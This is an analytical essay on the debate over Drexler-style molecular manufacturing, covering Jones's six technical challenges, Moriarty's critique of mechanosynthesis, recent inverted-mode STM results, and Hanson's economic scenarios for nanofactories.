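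Jones first asked whether the machine parts would keep their shape. Atoms at a bare crystal surface lack neighbours on one side, so some of their bonds have nothing to attach to. These atoms often shift and bond to each other, which physicists call surface reconstruction. Drexler's gears and bearings are so small that much of their material is surface, and many of their bonds are under strain. Designers had drawn them with software that assumes a structure is stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is badly distorted. Jones thought this assumption unsafe because experiments had shown that some small diamond clusters acquire a skin of graphite-like carbon.

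A part does not need to be in its most stable form if leaving its current form would take too much energy. How long it stays in that form depends strongly on temperature. By the usual rough estimate, a rearrangement with an energy barrier of 1.5 electronvolts happens at a given site about once in 50,000 years at 27 °C, but about once in nine days at 127 °C. Jones asked for quantum-chemical calculations of the stability of particular machine parts, and then for simulations in which atoms could break and form bonds.

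In a point-by-point reply, the futurist Michael Vassar said that diamond lattices of dozens or hundreds of atoms are known to be stable well above room temperature. Adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms with hydrogen on the outside, stays intact when it melts at about 270 °C. The hydrogen fills the carbon atoms' spare bonds, which makes them much less likely to rearrange. But a compact cage is easier to keep stable than a strained gear, and the working tip of a tool needs exposed, reactive atoms.

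Brian Wang, a blogger who supported Drexler, pointed to a new study by Freitas, Merkle and others. The study used more than 10,000 hours of computing time to analyze tools for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond, and found that the placement should work at room temperature. Wang accused Jones of moving the goalposts when this did not satisfy him. Jones welcomed the study, but it was about placing atoms and didn't answer his question of whether the finished gears would be stable.

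His next objection was thermal noise. At room temperature every part of a machine vibrates, and the size of the vibration depends on how stiff the part is. If the part behaves like a spring, its average stored energy in one direction is half of kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The typical displacement is then:

spread = √(kT / stiffness)

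At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the position of an arm's tip has a spread of about 0.02 nanometres if the arm's stiffness is 10 newtons per metre, and about 0.2 nanometres if it is 0.1 newtons per metre. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is about 0.15 nanometres long, so the spread is about an eighth of a bond length for the stiffer arm and more than a whole bond length for the softer one.

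Suppose that a reaction fails if the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off target along one axis. The stiffer arm would miss about once in a million attempts, and the softer arm about three times in five. Doubling the stiffness from 10 to 20 newtons per metre would cut the misses to a few in a trillion. These figures support Drexler's case by showing how much reliability a designer can gain from stiff materials, but they also show how badly a machine could perform if it turned out somewhat softer than its designer assumed.

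Jones agreed that *Nanosystems* gives the right framework for this calculation. Drexler had applied it to the tip of a positioning arm and found that the spread could be smaller than an atom. Jones called this necessary for such machines to work, but not obviously sufficient. The arm's base, the frame it is attached to, and the gears and bearings that connect the tip to a motor all flex too. If a hundred parts, each with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, formed a single chain, its stiffness would be only 0.1 newtons per metre, and its far end would wander by 0.2 nanometres.

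An engineer would brace the parts and keep the chain short, so this example is close to a worst case. But in the simulations Jones had seen, the software pinned the machines to fixed points, which no real mounting can provide. He asked for simulations of fairly complex mechanisms whose mountings vibrate too.

Vassar's answer was to cool the machine. The spread falls only with the square root of the temperature, so cooling with liquid nitrogen would roughly halve it. The stiffer arm would then almost never miss, but the softer arm would still miss about a third of the time.

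The third problem was friction. When engineers shrink silicon machines, the moving parts often stick together and fail. Freitas and Merkle had replied in 2004 that the surfaces of silicon machines are very rough on the scale of molecules, whereas atomically smooth surfaces should slide easily. They cited an experiment in which nested carbon nanotubes slid almost without friction, and simulations by groups at NASA and Caltech in which nanoscale gears and pumps ran well above their design speeds.

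Jones accepted that clean diamond has very low friction by ordinary standards. But he cited simulations from 1992, directly comparable with *Nanosystems*, in which friction was much higher than Drexler had estimated. He also questioned whether friction was a useful concept for parts so small. Moving a part stretches its bonds. As long as the bonds act like perfect springs, the machine's motion stays separate from the random vibrations of its atoms. When the bonds stretch further, energy leaks from that motion into the vibrations and heats the part. Because Drexler's supporters expected very high power in very small volumes, even a slight leak could make the parts hot enough to change shape. Jones asked them to take account of a decade of new research on nanoscale friction and to simulate simple machines under power.

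Wang and Vassar answered that the machines could run slower and cooler. Vassar guessed that a factor of two or three in speed might spread the first year of radical transformation over two years. He was right on this narrow point. If the self-reproduction time rose from 1,000 to 3,000 seconds, Drexler's 36 doublings would take thirty hours instead of ten, which is still far from gradual. Friction would have to slow the machines far more to affect the dispute over suddenness. A factor of 10,000, for example, would raise the self-reproduction time to almost four months.

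The machines would also need a motor. *Nanosystems* describes one that works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse, with electric charge turning a rotor. Jones thought the design ingenious but far from complete. Drexler had not specified the materials, which had to hold electrons with different strengths, and any metal among them might have an unstable surface. Because touching surfaces would stick, electrons would have to cross a small gap by quantum tunnelling. As a rule of thumb, the current across such a gap falls tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres. A vibration of 0.02 nanometres would therefore change the current by more than half, and one of 0.2 nanometres would change it a hundredfold.

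Jones asked for a design worked out atom by atom and then tested. Vassar replied that diamond or nanotube pistons could bring in force from outside, and Wang suggested lasers. This objection is less serious than the others because it concerns one component, which may have substitutes.

Drexler's machines were to work in what he called a eutactic environment, a sealed space with no stray molecules. A single molecule of water or oxygen might react with an exposed tool and ruin it. But a factory has to take in raw materials and deliver products, and people who work with vacuum chambers know that most problems occur at the openings. Drexler had sketched a mill that would admit only selected molecules, and his supporters pointed to the pumps in cell membranes as evidence that such devices are possible. Jones replied that those pumps work only because they are flexible, and that a cell can tolerate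 some mistakes.

Jones asked for a rigid valve or pump that would exclude water and oxygen "with 100% efficiency". Nobody could meet that standard, and Jones explained in the comments that thermodynamics appears to forbid perfect separation. One reader proposed the industrial standard called six sigma, or about 3.4 failures in a million. Making a kilogram of diamond from acetylene takes about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules. If the factory met an equal number of unwanted molecules, a six-sigma filter would let in almost 10²⁰ of them. If filters failed independently, three in a row would let in about a billion, and five would probably let in none. So ordinary engineering may solve the problem, although nobody had designed the rigid filter, and Jones warned that real ones get clogged.

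The last challenge was to find a path from present technology to the first machine. Drexler's supporters disagreed about this. Freitas wanted to build diamond structures directly with scanning probe microscopes, which move a very fine tip over a surface. Moriarty had already raised detailed objections to one such proposal. Drexler preferred his staged route from soft machines to hard ones, and repeated this in a letter to Physics World about Jones's article. Jones could not see how to get from one to the other, because soft machines need water and flexibility while hard ones need a vacuum and stiffness. He asked for a concrete proposal and for more cooperation with people who use the microscopes.

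Vassar took this objection to mean that whatever nobody has done probably can't be done. That is unfair to Jones, who had said that he could not judge feasibility without a proposal. The missing path is a strong reason to doubt that assemblers were near in 2005, though it doesn't show that they are impossible.

### One code for all materials

Phoenix answered Jones's 2004 post by denying that molecular manufacturing depends on diamond. He argued that it combines the predictability of engineering with the "digital" nature of strong chemical bonds, which are either present or absent. Engineers could therefore design nanoscale machines without dealing with the complexity of biology, and for many uses the choice of chemistry would not matter much.

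Jones objected that matter is not digital. A computer can represent any file in ones and zeros, and a general-purpose factory would need a similarly small set of operations for making everything. If it had only a few chemical reactions, he argued, it could make only a few materials, perhaps one, and no single material meets every need. In *Debate with "Soft Machines" continues*, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute replied that computers already describe molecules as lists of atoms and bonds, and that needing a simple code does not limit anyone to one material.

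Peterson was right about the code, but a file that describes a molecule doesn't provide a way to make it, since each new kind of bond may need its own tool and reaction. Jones went too far in the other direction when he suggested a single material, since the ribosome makes many different proteins. But even if a factory with a short list of reactions could copy itself, its owner would have to buy everything it couldn't make, and so would be less self-sufficient than the owner of a machine that builds almost anything.

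### The forecasts

In his 2004 post Jones quoted a forecast from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix worked: "A fabricator within a decade is plausible – maybe even sooner". Jones thought this highly implausible even if the necessary science was already understood and only the engineering remained. The decade ended in 2014 without a fabricator. That doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since a plausible event may not happen, but the center also urged people to prepare for a fabricator arriving that soon, and anyone who did would have prepared too early.

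In the discussion of his six challenges, Jones called a fifteen-year timeline "simply not credible", and he was right about that too. The fifteen years would have ended in about 2020.

Kurzweil's dates came from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he predicted that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence and transform the world. According to Jones, Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. The year 2025 passed without any molecular manufacturing. The essay *Techno-pipe dreams* quotes a looser prediction from the same book, that nanotechnology-based devices in the 2020s would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. About three years remain for that prediction to come true, and nobody has built even a primitive assembler.

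Jones's own forecasts were more modest. Around 2010 he predicted in The Observer that "stubborn physics" would prevent Kurzweil's singularity, and that the next twenty-five years would bring cheap solar power, better medicine at the scale of the cell, and computing everywhere. Solar power did become very cheap, but mostly because manufacturers made conventional silicon panels in enormous numbers, whereas Jones had expected new ways of making the cells.

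The six challenges also remained largely open. An interviewer from h+ Magazine later asked Jones how much progress Drexler's supporters had made on them, and the Foresight Institute reprinted his answer in *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* Jones knew of some work on stability, thermal noise and friction, which followed the release of the design program NanoEngineer but had apparently stopped around 2008. He knew of none on the motor or the sealed environment. James Lewis, who wrote the institute's commentary, conceded that the issues were "largely unanswered" and that nobody had published a detailed path from soft machines to nanofactories.

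### Why progress was slow

Jones returned to the subject around the turn of 2026, in the Soft Machines post *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*. The post reviewed *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker's critique of Silicon Valley's hopes for technology. Jones wrote that there had been "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's version of nanotechnology. A few months later, in *The slow road to digital matter*, he compared three explanations for this lack of progress, which he called political, practical and conceptual.

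Many of Drexler's supporters prefer the political explanation. Josh Hall, a long-standing advocate of nanotechnology, blamed the scientific establishment, and Becker quotes him as saying that $1 billion a year for a decade would have been enough. Drexler wrote in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that the National Research Council's favourable recommendations ran counter to federal science politics at the time. The lobbying that removed the feasibility study from the 2003 nanotechnology bill gives this explanation some support, and Jones agrees that American scientists treated Drexler unfairly.

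Jones doesn't think this explains the result. Senior scientists have influence, but a younger scientist can make a career by proving a Nobel laureate wrong. The dispute was also mostly American and did not constrain laboratories in Europe, Korea, Japan or China. If $10 billion had been enough, he argued, somebody outside the United States would have done it.

The last step is the weakest. A government would have to believe in the project before spending $10 billion on it, and the physicists advising other governments had mostly read the same literature and had the same doubts. The fact that no country tried is evidence that few experts anywhere found the idea promising, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if one had tried.

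In 2006, in the comments on his six challenges, Jones compared molecular manufacturing with DNA nanotechnology, in which researchers design strands of DNA that fold and join into chosen shapes. While preparing a lecture, he had gone through more than 500 papers that cited one important DNA nanotechnology paper from 1998. No government had announced a major programme for the field, and leading researchers complained that money was hard to find. People had joined because the early results persuaded them. Molecular manufacturing, by contrast, had a handful of papers and a tiny core of activists. Jones had himself supported a British grant of about $1.7 million for a project with "molecular manufacturing" in its title, so he was not trying to deny the subject funding.

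Wang answered that DNA was easier to work with, that the human genome project had already paid for many of the tools, and that a young scientist who chose mechanosynthesis was taking a serious risk. These reasons are plausible, but if researchers stayed away because the work was hard and early results were unlikely, then difficulty explains a good part of the lack of funding.

Jones's conceptual explanation is that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology. Cells prove that nanoscale machines can work, but the machines in cells have soft, flexible parts that make use of random motion, so their success isn't evidence that tiny versions of ordinary machinery would work. In his 2026 post, Jones pointed out that the approaches that had been demonstrated in the laboratory, such as DNA nanotechnology and the molecular motors for which Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, bear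 very little resemblance to Drexler's machinery. He added that if this explanation is right, it isn't clear that AI would help.

Freitas and Merkle had argued the opposite from the same evidence. Cells contain recognisable struts, bearings, ratchets and motors, they wrote, so machine-like designs clearly work at that scale, and stiffer materials should improve them. Jones is right that a flexible motor does not show that a rigid one would run. But evolution had to work in water and could only modify what living things already had, so the absence of diamond gears from cells is not evidence that they would fail. Biology therefore does not settle the question, which comes back to the practical difficulties.

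The practical explanation has the best support. Jones thinks that Drexler's supporters underestimated how hard the work would be, which would explain why their predicted dates proved wrong. At the Nottingham debate, the physicist Laurence Eaves told them that they kept dismissing possible showstoppers, but that he could not see "any show-starters". By 2026 a few experiments had made a start. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Kirby, 2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface and joining them into short chains, and *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes related work. These experiments concern the path to a first machine, where Jones had seen little progress, but do not yet address the gears, the motor or the sealed factory.

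## Philip Moriarty's objections and the laboratory record

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, belonged to a group that had spent about a decade moving single molecules with scanning probe microscopes. These microscopes sense atoms through a tiny current or force at the tip. They can also push atoms around or pick them up, which is why Robert Freitas hoped to build diamond with one. In December 2004 Jones published Moriarty's eight-page critique of Freitas's plan in the Soft Machines post *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* Moriarty had addressed the critique to Chris Phoenix, who replied, and by late January their correspondence ran to 56 pages.

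### Two carbon atoms at a time

Freitas wanted to place carbon dimers, pairs of bonded carbon atoms, on a diamond surface, and *How To Make a Nanodiamond* describes a tool for doing this. Chemists would first make the tool's working end in bulk, as a molecule of fused diamond-like cages with a dimer on top. They would then fix these molecules upside down to a surface and grow a diamond crystal around each one from hot gas. The crystal would be a handle big enough to break off and mount in a microscope.

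Placing one dimer takes several operations. In a reply to his critics, Jones listed them roughly as follows: strip the hydrogen from a chosen point on the surface, fetch a building block, carry it to the point, bond it there, and put hydrogen back if necessary. Stripping hydrogen and placing carbon require different tools, so the operator must switch tools and find the same atom again. The tool that places carbon needs a new dimer after each use.

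Freitas and Merkle later set out the requirements in the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*. They wanted a microscope that could travel a micrometre and return to within 0.02 to 0.05 nanometres of its target. Scaled up a billion times, that is like making a one-kilometre round trip and stopping within two to five centimetres of the starting point.

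### Moriarty's objections and Phoenix's replies

Moriarty doubted that anyone could make the tool. The handle would work only if the crystal grew as an inverted pyramid with the molecule at its point. Phoenix had written that experimenters had already grown diamond on other molecules in this way. Moriarty answered that they had grown crystals from seeds, but not inverted pyramids. Jones thought the pyramids would probably not form.

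Phoenix replied that Freitas had a second method, which was to lower a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and let the two bond. Phoenix admitted that the bonds would be random and the tool less stiff. Freitas himself had called the result inferior because it gave poor control over the molecule's position and orientation, a serious defect in a tool for placing atoms exactly.

A blunt tip causes trouble even if its chemistry is right. One reaction in *Nanosystems* brings two tools together at right angles, aimed at points a few tenths of a nanometre apart. In the comments on Soft Machines' follow-up to *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, Moriarty cited diamond tips carved with ion beams, whose ends had a radius of about 30 nanometres. He reckoned that even one nanometre would be too blunt. A reader, Hal Finney, objected that Drexler was describing a mature technology, not one that relied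 on the tips then available. Finney was right about the aim of *Nanosystems*, but Moriarty's objection still counts against Freitas, who was proposing something to try soon.

Moriarty also expected unwanted reactions at the surface. Hydrogen-covered diamond is one of the few surfaces whose atoms mostly stay in place, but the operator has to remove hydrogen to build on it, and the bare spot will react with whatever reaches it first. Freitas and Merkle estimated that in a typical ultra-high vacuum, a stray molecule would spoil the spot after about 1,000 seconds. They suggested working inside a tiny sealed box. At the same pressure, a box of 10,000 cubic micrometres would contain about a third of a molecule on average, though its walls and tools could release more molecules.

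Errors were another problem. In the simulations then available, a dimer tool worked about 20 per cent of the time, so ten placements in a row would succeed about once in ten million attempts. Moriarty said that he and Phoenix had not addressed error rates in their letters. Errors are also hard to find with a conventional microscope, because the operator has to inspect the result with the same tip that has just reacted.

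Simulations soon improved. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, a germanium version of the tool placed the dimer successfully at both 80 kelvin and room temperature. This answered the complaint about the 20 per cent, but the model started with a finished tool in position, which Moriarty thought nobody could provide.

Moriarty conceded that he had sometimes confused problems of chemistry with problems of engineering a whole system. He rejected the suggestion that Drexler was a crank, praised Freitas for making a proposal detailed enough to criticise, and offered to try a step or two in his own laboratory if someone found a plausible mechanism. He and Freitas agreed to continue in private as collaborators, but he also said the exchange had made him a firmer critic of molecular manufacturing.

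Phoenix conceded little on the main question. He thought that if one reaction or material failed, researchers could try another, and that they needed only one family of materials to work. This is a good answer to the claim that assemblers are impossible, but a poor one on timing, because each replacement needs its own tools and tests. Jones added that every system researchers discard takes them further from a machine that can make anything.

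### A few materials or nearly all of them

Moriarty accepted the principle of computer-controlled chemistry on single molecules, which he called "inspiring yet demonstrably valid" in *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?* (Moriarty, 2005). He thought it could work for a narrow, well-chosen set of materials, and that Drexler had chosen hydrogen-covered diamond for good reasons. But he said the further claim that such machines could make virtually anything was fundamentally flawed.

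Moriarty argued that a design worked out for one material does not carry over directly to another, because their chemistry differs in detail. Jones added that bonds can differ even within one material, for example between an edge and the middle of a flat surface, so a step that works in one place may fail in another. Phoenix expected that a few tools could handle these differences with small changes to their path for each new situation, much as a computer uses a few kinds of instruction with different numbers. The Foresight Institute saw no reason why molecular machines could not build any material that can exist. But the machines have to work on a half-built surface, which can be unstable even if the finished material is stable.

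Freitas and Merkle's programme was already fairly narrow. Their Nanofactory Collaboration expected to make most of its materials from twelve elements. A commentary accompanying the abstract of *Horizontal Ge-Substituted Polymantane-Based C2 Dimer Placement Tooltip Motifs for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (Freitas, Allis and Merkle, 2006) accepted that no single tip could be expected to make every possible structure. Freitas and Merkle published *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* in 2008. When Jones raised his six challenges again that year, they answered in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* that these were known research problems, "not showstoppers".

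Whether a factory could make almost any product depends on who is right about the materials. If one set of tools can handle nearly all of them, a new product needs only a new data file, and the first factory could change most industries at once. If each material needs its own tools and reactions, each will also require its own research project. A factory limited to diamond might still copy itself, but copper wire and medicines would come later, or from someone else.

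### Experiments before 2025

In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM positioned single xenon atoms on nickel, to which they were attached only weakly, without strong chemical bonds. Two groups joined single atoms and molecules into new molecules in 1999 and 2000. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan removed chosen silicon atoms from a surface by pressing on it with an atomic force microscope, and put an atom back into a gap. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues drew patterns at room temperature by exchanging atoms, such as tin for silicon, between a microscope tip and a semiconductor surface.

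Whether these experiments count as mechanosynthesis depends on the definition. Phoenix accepted an ordinary microscope tip as a molecular tool, but Moriarty required a tool whose reactive end someone had chosen in advance. By that standard, nobody had yet performed the most basic reaction in *Nanosystems*, mechanically removing a single hydrogen atom. His standard is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "mechanosynthesis" requires, but it suits manufacturing, which depends on being able to make the same tool repeatedly.

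Moriarty then won funding to attempt the experiments himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reported that the work on diamond was going badly and the work on silicon somewhat better. Moriarty hoped that by 2040 a computer could build nanostructures on instruction, without a human operator. He also said Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis.

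By 2014 Moriarty favoured silicon over diamond because large, flat surfaces with few defects are easier to prepare in silicon. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he said that nobody had yet built a three-dimensional nanoscale object one atom at a time while controlling every atom's path. He thought that, optimistically, this might be possible in about thirty years, for small objects and without any way to scale it up.

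### The results of 2025 and 2026

The next advance came from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose papers Freitas and Merkle co-author. In December 2025, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) described a way around the problem of the tip's unknown structure.

They reversed the usual roles of the microscope's probe and sample. Their moving probe ends in a broad, flat area of silicon, which they clean by heating it to about 1,200 °C. Tall molecules stand on a second silicon surface opposite the probe. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip of known structure and produces an image of the flat probe above it. The building takes place on the probe. When a molecule has reacted, the operator moves to a fresh one, uses it to inspect the same site, and then carries out the next reaction there. This addresses much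 of what Moriarty had complained about, including changing tools and checking the result.

The top of each molecule is a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine cap. A voltage removes the iodine and exposes a reactive carbon atom. The researchers then set the voltage to zero and move the probe closer, going 0.05 nanometres further at each attempt. An energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps a hydrogen atom on the silicon until the probe is close enough for the barrier to vanish. The hydrogen then moves to the carbon, where its energy is about 2 electronvolts lower. This worked in 27 of 28 trials at 4.4 kelvin. It was the basic reaction that Moriarty had said was missing, and it used the same kind of reactive carbon tip that Drexler had described 33 years earlier, though on silicon rather than diamond.

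In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (May 2026), Cowie and colleagues used these molecules to add carbon. They removed two hydrogen atoms from a chosen spot on hydrogen-covered silicon and pressed a carbon dimer into the gap. The dimer went where they wanted in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent). They arranged nine dimers in an X and also stacked dimers to make chains of four carbon atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four placements, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, so all four should succeed about 70 per cent of the time.

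These results count against Smalley's claim that sticky fingers are a fundamental obstacle. As the tool withdraws, the dimer is bonded to both a germanium atom in the tool and a silicon atom in the surface, and one of those bonds has to break. Calculations put the strengths of the two bonds within about 0.06 electronvolts of each other, with the germanium bond slightly stronger. In the experiments, however, the germanium bond nearly always broke, releasing the dimer from the tool. Nobody could have predicted the 93 per cent figure from the calculations, and Moriarty had insisted on experiments for this kind of reason.

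The same tool did much worse on bare silicon. Blue and colleagues reported in June 2026 that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and that in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. They then replaced the molecule's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs to make a tool for removing silicon. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. They used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size and, in one case, to remove a stray atom left by an earlier step, which is a first form of error correction.

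These results give some support to both sides of the 2005 argument. Changing the surface cut the success rate from 93 to 54 per cent, as Moriarty and Jones would have expected. But a small, deliberate change to the tool gave the researchers a reliable new operation, which is closer to what Phoenix expected. So far the comparison covers two elements and a few sites on one crystal. According to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, conference abstracts suggest that the company is now working on carbon groups that include hydrogen.

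The reliability is impressive for chemistry but very low for manufacturing. If each placement succeeds 93 per cent of the time, a structure of 100 dimers would come out perfect about once in 1,400 attempts. Even 100 successes in 100 placements would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent.

### The scale gap

Suppose that an instrument weighs 2 kilograms, is made of carbon, and can place ten carbon atoms a second. The time it needs to place its own mass is:

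atoms = (2,000 g ÷ 12 g per mole) × 6.02 × 10²³ ≈ 10²⁶

time = 10²⁶ ÷ 10 per second = 10²⁵ seconds

That is about 3 × 10¹⁷ years, or more than twenty million times the age of the universe. Finishing in 10,000 seconds, the figure in *Nanosystems* for a one-kilogram object, would require 10²¹ tips working at once. Ten atoms a second is a generous assumption, since Cowie and colleagues stopped to take an image after every small approach.

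The plan, however, is to build one tiny machine this way and have it build others, rather than to build a whole factory. The replicator Drexler described in 1986 would have at most a billion atoms, and one tip placing ten a second would finish it in about three years. Accuracy is harder to achieve than speed. Unless the operator could find and repair errors, the tip could fail only about seven times in ten billion placements to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake. Present failure rates are around a hundred million times higher.

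If the first replicator also worked at ten atoms a second, it would take three years to copy itself. That is much faster than the world economy doubles, but it would leave rivals plenty of time to react. Drexler expected a nanoscale arm to be about a hundred thousand times faster, and the experiments so far give no evidence either way.

### Money or difficulty

Moriarty wrote in 2005 that no experimental programme to develop mechanosynthesis existed. Ten years later Open Philanthropy still found no focused effort towards atomically precise manufacturing. So hardly anyone was trying to get results during most of the period in which critics pointed to the lack of them.

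A Canadian project then provided something close to a test. In July 2019 the government put C$40 million into a C$220 million project at CBN Nano Technologies, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019). Henderson's *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (2019) said the project was planned to last five years. Its budget was roughly US$170 million, a little more than the $150 million over ten years that Jones had told Open Philanthropy would significantly grow the field.

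Within seven years of the announcement, the company had performed the missing hydrogen reaction, placed carbon with better than 90 per cent success and begun to correct errors. Nobody had managed this in the previous 25 years, so lack of money and people probably explains much of the delay in these first steps. It doesn't explain all of the delay, because the company could draw on decades of progress in microscopes and computing, and Moriarty had found diamond difficult to work with even when he had funding.

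The project also gives some idea of how difficult the remaining work will be. The government announced it as the first atomically precise manufacturing on a commercial scale, with fraud-proof security features among the intended products. Two years after the project's five-year term ended, the published structures contained at most a few dozen atoms, on silicon, at 77 kelvin or below. More money would probably have brought these results forward by years, perhaps by a decade or more. But even with more money, a nanofactory by 2015 or 2020 seems much less likely, because the remaining steps include a wider set of reactions, vastly better accuracy, and a machine that can work by itself.

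The experiments are therefore better evidence for slow progress than for impossibility. They also came with plenty of warning, including patents and a government press release six years before the first of these papers. Progress in this field has been gradual, but it has not been widely shared. All three papers come from one company, which treats the underlying data as its intellectual property.

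## Robin Hanson's economics of nanotechnology

Few economists have asked what would happen to prices, trade and military power if someone built a factory that could make goods to atomic specification. The main exception is Robin Hanson of George Mason University, who worked out his views on the Extropians' mailing list, where enthusiasts debated future technology, and later presented them to the US government.

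The National Science Foundation held a workshop on nanotechnology's effects on society in September 2000. Hanson (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, told the list that he had complained about the resulting report, and that the organisers of the next workshop had then invited him. His short paper for that workshop, *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* (2006), takes no side on whether assemblers are possible. He thought radical scenarios were less likely than mild ones but would matter more if they came true. So he set out the economic conditions that a radical scenario needs, starting with the mildest and adding one at a time.

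### Five conditions

The mildest scenario, atomic precision, requires only that manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them. This might bring smaller and cheaper computers and sensors, and perhaps tiny medical implants. Some of these products might have social effects, but the scenario involves no break with ordinary growth. A draft that Hanson posted three weeks before the workshop required atom-scale manufacturing to be cheap, but the published version requires only that it be feasible. The Ottawa researchers who placed pairs of carbon atoms on cold silicon have met that weaker condition in a laboratory, with no visible effect on the economy.

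In the next scenario, general-purpose plants that need fewer kinds of inputs replace most specialised ones. Hanson compares them to computers. A chip built only to process signals does the job faster than a general-purpose computer, with fewer transistors and less energy. Computers still displaced most such chips, because they became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them and because writing a program was usually easier than designing a device. General plants would replace specialised ones for the same reasons, if these savings outweighed the extra time, energy and materials that general plants use.

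Different products would pass that test at different times. Suppose a specialised line costs $100,000 to set up and then makes chairs for $10 each, while a general plant needs $1,000 of design work and makes them for $12. The general plant is cheaper for any run below 49,500 chairs, and that number rises as the plant improves. Plants can also be more or less general. Hanson's examples range from a plant that makes most consumer goods to one that makes most kinds of mattress. He describes the scenario as mature 3D printing, which doesn't need atomic precision. So far 3D printers have taken over a few niches, such as hearing-aid shells, but most mass production still uses other methods. If general plants spread, Hanson expected more variety, faster changes of product and factory workers who were less specialised.

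Local production means that small plants in or near homes do most of the manufacturing. These plants would have to make a very wide range of goods and almost never need a person to find and fix a fault. Most of the cost of transport and factory labour would disappear. Buyers would still pay for energy, materials, waste disposal, rent of the plant, marketing, regulation and design.

With over-capacity, the local plants are so fast and cheap that they usually stand idle, as home computers do. Capital then adds very little to the cost of each product, and most of the price covers design, marketing and regulation, as it does with software and music. Hanson had pointed out to the mailing list that most existing factories could also make an extra unit cheaply if they had time to spare, but they don't have it because their owners run them near capacity.

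Hanson's final condition is self-reproduction, meaning that a local plant can copy itself in much less than a year. He thought this very hard to design and treated it as only one possible route to over-capacity. He told the list that if a self-copying plant cost much more to develop than an ordinary general one, many ordinary plants might already be in use when it appeared, and the transition would be much less disruptive.

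The five conditions on Hanson's list can come true at different times, rather than all at once as in the popular picture of the assembler. A plant can be general without being precise, or automatic without being able to copy itself. It can also meet these conditions for some products years before others, and costs can fall throughout.

That makes a gradual arrival possible, but the steps could still come close together. A plant that can make nearly anything can probably make most of its own parts, so an advance in generality might bring self-reproduction soon after. Hanson is right that the radical scenarios are less likely than the mild ones, since each adds an assumption to the one before, but we can't infer from this how much time would pass between them.

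Hanson later argued that the burden of proof lay with Drexler. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, his response to Drexler's 2013 book *Radical Abundance*, he complained that Drexler's only reason to expect a sudden arrival was that people who had the full technology could do many things quickly. Jets can circle the world in a day or two, Hanson wrote, but that hardly meant that the first nation with any industry could take over the world. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that the technology will be developed quickly because it would work quickly. It works less well for the period after the first self-copying factory, because jets, unlike such factories, can't make copies of themselves.

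Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with one to three centuries still to go. At a steady pace, his percentages imply about 60 to 240 more years. Drexler replied that Hanson should not extrapolate from progress in "nanotechnology", since most of the work funded under that name was materials science. The Ottawa project's results give Drexler some support, because they suggest that the pace depends heavily on whether anyone is trying.

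### How much there is to save

Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, put manufacturing at about 15 per cent of GDP and the physical capital used in manufacturing at about 5 per cent. The only direct benefit expected from control over atoms is to make that capital cheap. If it became free and nothing else changed, the economy would be about 5 per cent richer. If all manufacturing became free, it would be about 18 per cent richer. Hanson also says that the world economy doubles roughly every fifteen years. At that rate, the first gain equals about one year of ordinary growth and the second about three and a half years.

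Hanson's argument is a useful answer to the idea that assemblers would make everything nearly free, because rent, haircuts and nursing would not get much cheaper. But it underestimates the whole effect, because it leaves out goods that nobody can make today at any price, and a military advantage need not show up in GDP. A reply on the mailing list objected that one can't generalise from present-day manufacturing. Hanson also told the list that manufacturing accounts for 15 per cent of the cost of most consumer goods, apparently carrying over his figure for GDP. But GDP includes many services, so manufacturing's share of the price of a chair must be larger than its share of the economy.

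In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, Robert Freitas (2006), who is not an economist, estimated the price of home-made goods. He imagined a ten-kilogram machine that costs $4,400 and makes a kilogram of products an hour. If it runs half the time for ten years, it makes about 44,000 kilograms, so its purchase price adds ten cents to the cost of each. He thought that taxes, licence fees, regulation and other charges would add at least twenty cents more. Even with free materials and energy, products would therefore cost at least thirty cents a kilogram, with at least two-thirds of that coming from charges unrelated to manufacturing.

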